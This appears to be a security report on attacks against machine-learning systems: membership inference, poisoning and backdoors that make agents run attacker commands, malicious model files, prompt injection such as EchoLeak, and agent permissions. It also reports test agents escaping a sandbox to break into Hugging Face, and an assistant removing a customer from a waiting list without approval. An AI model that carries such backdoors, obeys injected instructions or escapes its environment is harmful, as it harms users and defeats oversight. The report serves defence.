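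In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker 256 shadow models and varied how the developer trained the target model. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results when the attacker wrongly identifies 0.1% of non-members as members of the training data. The last column is calculated from those results for a population of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are in the training data.

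| How the developer trained the model | Accuracy on new images | Members identified | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard research set-up | 93.6% | 10.3% | 51% |
| With stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 22% |
| With those measures, starting from a pretrained model | 97.0% | 0.5% | 5% |

The attacker can make fewer false accusations by setting a stricter cut-off, but has to choose it using the shadow models, and it may not suit the real model. With a target false-accusation rate of 0.001% and the same 1% of members, Jebreel and colleagues found that 67% of accusations were correct on average in attacks on the model in the second row, though this varied widely between runs on different targets. That is too unreliable to prove that somebody was in the data, but it may be enough to pick out people for further investigation.

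Measures against overfitting do little harm to accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 they slightly improved it. On a dataset of shopping records, they cut the share of members identified from 4.5% to 0.8%, while accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.2%. Query limits help much less here than against extraction, because the attack in this study used only one query for each shopping record and 18 for each image. Most of the work went into training the shadow models. Withholding confidence scores removes the most useful signal, but some attacks work from the predicted labels alone.

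### Model inversion

In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct what the training data looked like. Against a face-recognition model, the attacker might use a generator, a program trained on public photographs to produce realistic faces, and search for a generated face that the model confidently labels as the chosen person. The search is easiest for an attacker who has the model and can compute gradients. But *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) notes that attacks that use only the model's outputs can sometimes do better with the help of generators.

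The result is a typical example of a class, not a copy of a stored record. It may be a recognisable face if each class is one person, but a typical example of a "fraudulent payment" class reveals little about any customer.

Published success rates for model inversion are often much too high. Researchers usually count a reconstruction as successful if a second model, trained on the same private photographs as the attacked model, recognises the person. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found that both models recognise the person in many images that do not resemble them. They reassessed 27 attack set-ups by having Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model, compare the reconstructions with real photographs. In one set-up, the success rate fell from 91% to 28%, and none of the 27 reached 80%.

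Gemini can miss a match, which would make an attack look weaker than it is. Missed matches probably explain only a small part of the fall from 91% to 28%, because Gemini recognised about 94% of matching faces in a check with real photographs. Several attacks still succeeded almost 80% of the time when the attacker's public faces came from the same collection as the private ones, but one attack succeeded just 1.6% of the time when the public images were faces from works of art.

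### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. The developer caps each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results, the training procedure M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly labels 0.1% of non-members as members can identify at most 0.27% of members, because exp(1) is about 2.7. With ε = 8, exp(ε) is almost 3,000, so the formula gives no useful limit. Organisations often choose large values anyway. The NIST taxonomy reports that the 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61. The formula describes the worst case, so the real leak may be much smaller,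 but somebody has to attack the model to measure it.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), a study of medical imaging, one record is one X-ray. For a patient with three X-rays in the data, the guarantee would weaken from ε = 1 to ε = 3, and the factor would rise from 2.7 to about 20.

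Noise and capped influence make the model less accurate, and Jebreel and colleagues cite this loss and the extra computing time as reasons why few deployed systems use differential privacy. The size of the loss depends on ε, the data and the model. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) describes an earlier study of tissue images in which performance fell somewhat at reasonable privacy settings but stayed competitive. Accuracy probably falls most on rare cases, such as the frauds a fraud model has to detect, because the model has few records of them to learn from and the cap limits what each record can contribute.

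Differential privacy limits membership inference and the reconstruction of individual records. It offers no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects only the training data.

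## How can an attacker get in through training data, downloaded models and software?

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so engineers often start from one that somebody else has trained, as Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *PickleBall*, a study of the risks in sharing model files. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to sort referral letters. One developer trained a model on billions of words from the public web (pretraining), then on a smaller set of chosen examples so that it would follow instructions (post-training). A second developer trained it a little further on medical text (fine-tuning) and published the result on a model hub, a website for sharing models. The hospital's engineers download this version, load it with open-source software and run it on a server.

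Outsiders can interfere long before the hospital is involved. Anybody can put text on the web, and anybody with an account on a model hub can publish a model. The software that loads and serves the model comes from many suppliers and volunteers. Because the hospital controls only the last steps, faults introduced earlier carry over into its system.

### How training absorbs a backdoor

The linear fraud model from the previous section shows how a backdoor forms. Suppose the model has one more feature, x_t, which equals 1 if a payment contains the attacker's trigger (such as an odd combination of amount and merchant) and 0 otherwise. The attacker adds payments to the training data that look fraudulent, contain the trigger and carry the label "genuine" (y = 0).

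For each record, the training program works out how the error would respond to a small change in the trigger's weight. In a logistic model, that response is

(p − y) × x_t,

where p is the fraud probability that the model currently gives. For a poisoned payment with p = 0.62, the result is 0.62, so training lowers the weight. For an ordinary payment, x_t = 0 and the result is zero. A million ordinary payments therefore do nothing to push the weight back up.

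Suppose the weight ends up at −5. In the earlier example, the bank blocked a fraudulent payment with a score of 0.5. Adding the trigger lowers its score to −4.5 and its fraud probability from 0.62 to about 0.01, so the payment goes through. None of last year's payments contains the trigger, so if the bank validates the model on them, the −5 never enters a score and the model catches almost exactly as many frauds as a clean one would.

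In a neural network, many patterns share the same weights, so training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. But a tester is unlikely to find the trigger by chance. A two-word trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 words could be any of 2.5 billion ordered pairs.

Poisoning can also work without a trigger, in which case it affects the model's responses to ordinary inputs. For instance, an attacker can make a medical language model repeat a false claim about a drug. A test can reveal this if it includes questions about that drug.

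### The 250-document study

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker who needed to poison a fixed percentage would have to plant more documents as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models do require more poisoned documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and Britain's Alan Turing Institute.

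The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, where a token is a word or part of one. The other half, which were all of the two smallest sizes, received either half or double that amount. The researchers placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data and ran each set-up three times. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

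The researchers measured the backdoor's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's text, meaning how unpredictable it was, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 planted documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that data would have to plant over 600 times as much text.

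The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. In one, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. The fine-tuning result may matter more to a bank or hospital, which is much more likely to fine-tune a model than to pretrain one.

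Gibberish is a nuisance that a user would notice. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger "low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the finding does not prove that 250 documents could teach a much larger model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also did not establish whether more complex behaviour takes more documents, or whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training. When they continued pretraining the language-switching model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened.

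The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. A filter for low-quality text would probably remove pages of random tokens. Planting text in public sources seems easier. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset.

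### Whether a backdoor survives further training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied two of the open questions. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and poisoned 0.1% of the data. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an AI agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was a command to download a program from the attacker's address and run it.

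They tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place in text the agent would read. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | File path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
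|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Because any success in 32 attempts counts, a result of 92.7% is possible even if the command appears in only about 8% of single attempts. That could still be enough for an attacker, because a deployed agent may encounter the same path many times a day. The file-path trigger also worked on paths that were not in the poisoned documents. An attacker might therefore be able to target one bank by using its name, although the experiment covered only one company's name.

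Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The poisoned agents never issued the malicious command on one set of ordinary command-line tasks.

The wording of the poisoned documents strongly affected how often the attack worked. Some documents were imitation conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others were ordinary technical notes that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time using the notes and 3.2% using the conversations. This makes filtering training data harder, because a technical note looks much less suspicious than a fake conversation.

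The attacks with high success rates used far more than 250 documents. A poisoning rate of 0.1% would require roughly 500,000. With 2,500 documents and the rare-character trigger, the largest agent issued the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as many documents scored lower, at 0.8%. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective file-path trigger at these low poisoning rates. So 250 documents can make a model write gibberish, but nobody has shown that so few can reliably make an agent run an attacker's program.

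In other experiments, later training removed much of the effect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), poisoned contributions to public discussion pages made models favour one name over another. After clean instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models more vulnerable. The two studies tested different behaviours, and only one used a trigger, so neither trend can be safely extended to models hundreds of times larger.

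In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests made it comply with over 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, also stopped this trigger from having an effect. Similar training barely changed the success rate in the agent experiment. A likely reason is that the preference examples dealt with harmful answers, which the poisoning in the 2026 paper was meant to produce, and had little to do with the commands the agent was poisoned to type.

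Anyone who downloads a fine-tuned copy may also get a backdoor from the original model. The hospital's letter-sorting model could carry one without the second developer knowing, and there is little reason to expect fine-tuning on referral letters to remove it. The second developer could also have added one. Many fine-tuned models come as adapters, small files of extra weights that modify a larger model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 15 poisoned examples were enough to plant a reliable backdoor in an adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 23 for one with 1.5 billion. The backdoor did not show in the adapter's performance on its normal task.

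### Model files that run code

A downloaded model can also do damage before it produces any output. Many developers save models with Pickle, a file format from the programming language Python. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object. One instruction can fetch a Python function by name, another can supply its arguments, and a third can call it. Normally, the function rebuilds part of the model. But an attacker can name a function that runs an operating-system command, and that command will run with the permissions of whoever loads the file.

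SafeTensors, a safer format available since 2022, stores the weights as plain data and has no instruction for calling a function, but Pickle remains common. Kellas and colleagues looked at the 16,661 repositories (pages that hold a model's files) with at least 1,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, in March 2025. About 44.9% contained a Pickle model. Some of these also offered a SafeTensors version. Publishers often leave the old Pickle file in place after converting a model.

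A more recent study, *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a much lower figure. Of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, 929 (9.3%) contained Pickle files. Kellas and colleagues also included older repositories. New models do seem to use Pickle much less often, but this does not help an organisation that downloaded its model in 2023.

Most Pickle files are harmless. In the sample that Qin and colleagues collected, Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 5,840 files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models using a legitimate function that attackers can also misuse. The researchers also inspected 685 files that had no scan result and found nothing malicious. They did not report inspecting the files labelled "safe" or "caution", so they can't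 rule out malicious files among those.

*Models Are Codes* (2024) reports that a three-month search of a Hugging Face mirror with 705,991 repositories found 91 malicious models, about one for every 7,800 repositories, and nine malicious dataset-loading scripts. The search began by looking for functions known to be dangerous, so it could have missed an attack that used an unfamiliar one. An attacker can make users more likely to download a malicious model by choosing a repository name one letter away from a well-known publisher's. Kellas and colleagues list this method, called typosquatting, among those that have carried over from conventional software.

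Scanners miss attacks and raise false alarms. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 harmless files it could read. Engineers who see that many false alarms may well learn to ignore the warnings. Seven files had Pickle content hidden in unusual packaging that none of the three scanners tested could read, though the software that loads models would have opened them. Qin and colleagues' own scanner caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, but they designed both the scanner and the benchmark.

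Formats other than Pickle can also run code. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) reports that Hugging Face's scanner had flagged just 38% of 13,466 files saved by unsafe methods, mainly because it looked only for Pickle.

Restricting what a file may do while it loads is safer than trying to recognise bad files. PyTorch, the most widely used software for developing models, now does this by default, allowing only a short list of functions. Kellas and colleagues found that 219 of 1,426 popular repositories offering only Pickle models (15.4%) contained a model that PyTorch would refuse to load this way. Some software libraries turn the protection off so that their models work. Kellas and colleagues built a loader that works out which functions each library needs. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their tests but also refused about a fifth of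 the harmless ones.

None of these measures detects a backdoor in the weights. A poisoned model in SafeTensors format would load safely and pass every file scan, because its harmful behaviour is stored as ordinary numbers.

### Faults in the surrounding software

An ML system also depends on tools that its users never see. A training cluster is a group of computers that runs jobs that staff submit. An experiment tracker records the settings and results of each training run and often stores the finished models. A model server loads a model and uses it to answer requests. All three run code or handle model files, so anyone who gains unauthorised access to one may be able to steal or replace a model.

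Hugging Face's data-processing software had two faults, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. One was in a loader that could run code supplied with a dataset. The other allowed template injection, in which software evaluates a user's text as an instruction, in this case text in a dataset's configuration. Both are familiar kinds of software fault, and an attacker can use them without knowing how a model works.

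In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. They first escaped OpenAI's isolated test environment. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, they did so through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI used to supply its test machines with software packages. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes the technical details of the two routes they then took into Hugging Face. The company said it had found no evidence that anyone had modified its public models or datasets.

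Security teams can easily overlook such tools. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media that data-processing pipelines get almost no security scrutiny, because teams concentrate on the application and treat the rest as supporting infrastructure. His firm sells security services and he gave no figures, but his view fits the way organisations make their inventories. A list of AI use cases would include the hospital's letter-sorting model, but probably not the experiment tracker that a data scientist installed to build it.

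### Signatures, provenance records and component lists

A publisher can attach a digital signature to a model file. A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. By checking the signature, a hospital can detect tampering on the hub or during the download. It can also detect an impersonated repository if it already knows which key belongs to the real publisher. But if the publisher unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data and then signed it, the backdoored model will still have a valid signature.

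A provenance record describes where a model came from, including its training data, the model it started from and who trained it. If researchers later find poisoned documents in a dataset, a hospital can use the record to check whether its model was exposed. If the publisher typed the record by hand, the hospital is relying on the publisher's claims. A record that the training system produced and signed automatically is harder to falsify, though it still can't show that the data was clean.

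A component list names the software libraries, models and datasets in a system. It is most useful after somebody announces a fault. If the fault is in a particular version of a model server, the hospital can look up which of its systems use that version instead of asking every team. OpenAI could not have learned of the flaw in its package software from such a list, because nobody had reported the flaw yet. For a third-party system, the hospital also depends on the supplier for the list, and may have no contractual right to it.

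Model cards, the short descriptions that publishers write for their models, give a rough idea of how thorough such records are likely to be. Appel cites a 2022 study in which fewer than half of models had a card. Fewer than a fifth of those cards had anything in the section on risks, limitations and biases, so under 10% of all the models had any such information on a card. Signing a file or recording every dataset takes more work than writing a card, so both are probably less common, though the study did not measure either. A signature also protects only people who check it, and a count of signed models would not show how many do.

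## What changes when language models are connected to records, payments and other tools?

A language model that only writes text can mislead its reader. Once an organisation connects it to customer records, email or a payment system, its text also determines what other software does. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as "look up customer 4417", and the program around it carries this out and returns the result to the model as text. Anyone who can add to the text that such an AI agent reads can try to steer its actions.

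### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens and repeatedly predicts the next one. For an insurer's claims assistant, the sequence might contain the insurer's standing instructions, an employee's request and the text of a repair bill. Developers put markers between these parts and train the model to give the insurer's instructions priority, but the model learns this only as a tendency, and no separate mechanism enforces it. Text in the repair bill that reads like an instruction may therefore change what the model does, a problem known as prompt injection.

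Databases have a similar problem with a much better solution. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database can never treat the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models have no equivalent protection, because they make no inherent distinction between data and instructions.

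In direct injection, the attacker is the user, such as a customer who tries to make a bank's chatbot reveal another person's balance. In indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in a document, email or web page that someone else's assistant will read. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve it. A bank can limit the damage from direct injection by giving the chatbot access only to the current customer's account. Indirect injection is harder to contain because the assistant may be working for an employee with wide access, and the attacker doesn't need an account.

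### A claim with hidden instructions

Suppose an insurer's assistant reads incoming claims and can query customer records and send emails. A claimant uploads a repair bill that contains a paragraph in white text on a white background. A person would not see the paragraph, but the program that extracts the bill's text includes it with the rest.

An employee asks the assistant to summarise the claim and request any missing papers. The hidden paragraph contains an instruction to look up other customers and include their details in the email to the claimant. If the model follows it, it writes a request for those customers' records, and the program carries out the request because the assistant has permission to read them. The model then puts the records in the email, and the program sends it. The employee sees an accurate summary of the claim and has no reason to suspect anything.

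This leak requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. The software developer Simon Willison calls the combination the "lethal trifecta" (Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). Removing any one of the three prevents the leak:

- **Private data.** If the assistant can open only the claim it is working on, the hidden paragraph can at most make it send claimants their own details.
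- **A way out.** If the assistant can't send emails or load anything from an outside address, other customers' records might appear on the employee's screen but would go no further unless the employee passed them on.
- **Untrusted text.** Reading claims is the assistant's job, so the insurer would have to split the work. One model, with no access to records or email, reads the bill and fills in a form with a date and an amount. Ordinary software checks that each entry is a valid date or number. A second model has access to the records but receives only the form, so the hidden paragraph never reaches it.

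These measures prevent leaks, but an injection can still do other damage. The first model might enter £9,000 instead of £900, and an agent that approves payments can lose the insurer money even without access to private data.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across Outlook, Word and Teams, met all three conditions in early 2025. It could read a user's emails and files, outsiders could email that user, and its answers could make the user's program fetch content from the internet. Researchers at the firm Aim Security found a vulnerability, which they called EchoLeak, that allowed a single email to make Copilot send confidential information to an attacker.

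According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack began when the user asked Copilot about a subject that the email mentioned, such as leave of absence. The user did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack could expose information from the user's earlier chats with Copilot, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that internal files and messages were also at risk. The attack got past Copilot's existing filter for injected instructions and its restrictions on outside links.

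Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, which required no action from customers, and the two companies published the details on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the official vulnerability record. A bank or hospital using Copilot could not have fixed the flaw itself, but it could have reduced the possible damage by limiting which files Copilot could read.

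No attacker is known to have used EchoLeak. Microsoft said it had no evidence of any attack, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded "Exploitation: none" on 14 June, three days after the disclosure. An attack could still have gone unnoticed. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, meaning that researchers showed it working against a product in everyday use. Willison considers it less novel, describing it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

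### How often injections succeed

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models. The agents worked in simulated settings, including finance and healthcare. Indirect injection made agents break their rules in 27.1% of sessions, and direct injection did so in 5.7%.

A later competition was harder because attackers usually also had to make the agent hide the attack from the user in its final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are per attempt rather than per session, so they can't be compared directly with those from the earlier competition.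 Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. An outsider would seldom know this much, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn.

Some newer tests produced higher rates. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, an average of 19.6% of attacks compromised the agent. The small GPT-5-Nano had a lower rate (8.4%) than GPT-5 (26.3%) or the later GPT-5.4 (12.6%), so a more capable model is not necessarily safer. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a rate of 8.4%, but its score for completing the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. An insurer could therefore end up with unfinished claims even when an injection fails.

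How often an injection succeeds also depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. Suppose a user asks for a workshop announcement based on some planning notes. An injection in the notes could tell the model to print "HACKED" instead, or to write the announcement with the wrong starting time. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared obvious diversions with answers that look right but contain an error, allowing three attempts per case. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, 3.2% of the standard attacks on language tasks succeeded, compared with 36.7% of those that aimed for a plausible error. In a claims summary, an error like this might move the date of an accident into the period of cover.

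### What repetition does to a low success rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 200, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The table includes the lowest and highest rates that Dziemian and colleagues measured.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
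|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An insurer might receive 200 documents in a morning, and the sender loses little if an attempt to manipulate the assistant through one of them fails. A short test can be falsely reassuring. If 1% of attempts succeed, a reviewer who makes 20 has an 82% chance of seeing no successes, and would need to make about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

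The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios. If they had spread these evenly and each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 30 scenarios should have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Some set-ups are evidently much easier to attack than others, so the average attack success rate for a model is a poor guide to the risk for one insurer's assistant. The formula overstates the danger from a person who keeps sending the same failed document and can understate it for somebody who learns from each failure.

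### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in documents, filter out suspicious text, or limit what the agent can do. Training and filtering appear most effective when tested against attacks that are fixed in advance. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier team tested twelve popular defences with attacks that adapted to them. The attacks' success rate rose from nearly zero to over 90%. Defences against evasion failed in much the same way.

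Models have improved since then. Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, report that attacks from the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They also built a stronger attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes and revise their attempts. It could still inject instructions into the most resistant models they tested, and all the models were more vulnerable when the attacker used a more capable model.

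Their experiment differs from an attack on an insurer in three ways. The actions they tried to cause were mostly harmless, such as logging vital signs when the user had asked to book a tutor, and a model might be less likely to obey an instruction to empty an account. They also switched off the protections that Google runs outside the Gemini models. Finally, their attacker received a score after every attempt, which an insurer's assistant would not provide. An outsider could get around the lack of scores by practising on another system first. In the competition, attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked against the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

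David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He advises organisations to be wary of any product that claims to stop it, and to consider not using a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk. Filters that block known phrases are especially weak, because attackers can keep rewording their instructions. His view is based on how current models work and may not apply to future ones, but organisations deploying agents today have to plan for the models available now.

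Limits on the agent's actions are more dependable because ordinary software enforces them even when the model has been fooled. Researchers have published several such designs, including CaMeL and FIDES. David C recommends that when a model reads text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule comes from an online discussion between Willison and another developer. A claimant may not look up other customers, so the assistant should not be able to while working on the claimant's bill.

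Such limits make an agent less useful. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that Copilot may miss relevant information if it ignores emails from outside the organisation. Restricting an agent's tools also doesn't prevent the altered dates and amounts that Gong and colleagues tested, because an agent can produce a false summary without using any tools. Someone would still have to check the important facts against the original document.

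### Whose permissions the agent uses

The easiest way to give an agent access is to give it all of its user's permissions. A claims handler might be able to open two million customer records but look at only forty a day. An agent with the same access could read thousands in an hour, and the log might show only the handler's name.

An agent can instead have its own account, but organisations often give that account broad access so the agent can work for everyone. A user with few rights may be able to get the agent to do something the user could not do directly. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies, because no fix removes the confusion itself.

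In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). In one of its invented scenarios, a purchasing agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each step. In another scenario, an employee outside the IT department asks an agent that installs updates to delete some firewall logs as well. The agent deletes them because the software checks the agent's permissions, not the employee's.

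The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires. The system should check permission at every request, since an approval given at start-up may no longer be valid. Access to powerful functions should expire once the job is done, and agents should not be able to alter logs. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

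Human approval helps only if the person can see what the agent is about to do. Dziemian and colleagues note that users tend to read only the final answer, and that the full record of an agent's actions is usually too long to inspect. For the claims assistant, the approval screen should therefore show the email's actual recipient and contents, copied by ordinary software, rather than the model's description of them.

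The guidance also says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out an assistant that can query an insurer's customer records. Yet it opens by saying that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". Some organisations are evidently going well beyond what the agencies consider safe.

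Tight permissions are useful even when there is no attacker. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, both without the user's approval. The assistant could not undo the removal. A booking system that let customers change only their own bookings would have prevented it, whatever the assistant tried.

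A reviewer can check an agent's permissions with more confidence than its resistance to injection. According to the Five Eyes guidance, current tests of agents can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use. By contrast, the insurer's settings show which records the assistant can open and where it can send data. The reviewer has to repeat this check whenever somebody connects a new tool, because even a feature that loads images from the web can leak private data.

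## What has been examined in finance, and what has not?

A 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that financial firms usually examine an AI system before they deploy it, but much less often afterwards. It also found that most firms rely on what the supplier tells them about the important systems they buy. Supervisors in the UK and Australia have also examined individual firms and found gaps in their testing.

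### A survey of 196 UK firms

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey in a series that began in 2019. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Most of the detailed results describe only the 105 firms that answered the full survey, not the whole sector.

The table compares the results with those in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Most of the 2026 figures come from Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary.

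| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all reported AI | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of highly material AI | about 33% (calculated) | 53% |
| Foundation models (2024) or generative AI (2026) as a share of reported AI | 17% | 56% |
| Share of the three largest cloud providers | 73% | 79% |
| Share of the three largest model providers | 44% | 54% |

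Legal 500 warns that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys. The mix matters because AI use varies within finance. In 2024, 95% of insurers used AI, compared with 57% of firms such as exchanges and payment companies. The 2024 survey also counted use cases, while the 2026 figures are for systems, and one system can serve several uses. These differences are probably too small to explain the growth in generative AI, but they could partly explain the rise in the third-party share from 33% to 39%.

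Firms rate the materiality of their own systems. The 2024 survey defined materiality as the impact of a use case, judged by factors such as how much money or how many customers it involves and how important it is to business decisions. A firm can apply this definition without considering what an attacker could gain. For example, a firm might give an internal search assistant a low rating because no decision depends on it, even though the assistant can open every customer's file.

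The 53% also depends heavily on a few firms, because ten respondents accounted for 62% of all the highly material systems. The share of these ten firms' systems that came from suppliers could be anywhere from about 24%, if the other firms bought all of theirs, to about 85%, if the others bought none. We therefore can't tell from the overall figure whether the largest banks mostly buy or build their highly material systems.

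Firms know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% did so for third-party systems. Each firm judged its own understanding. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on supplier assurances and contracts. The supplier may have tested the system thoroughly, but a bank that has not seen the results can't know which attacks the supplier tried.

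The survey found that 94% of firms had AI policies, principles or standards, and 84% had a central governance or model risk forum. Human approval, review before deployment and checks on suppliers were also widespread. Ongoing monitoring, periodic review and leakage testing, which checks whether a system reveals confidential information, were significantly less common.

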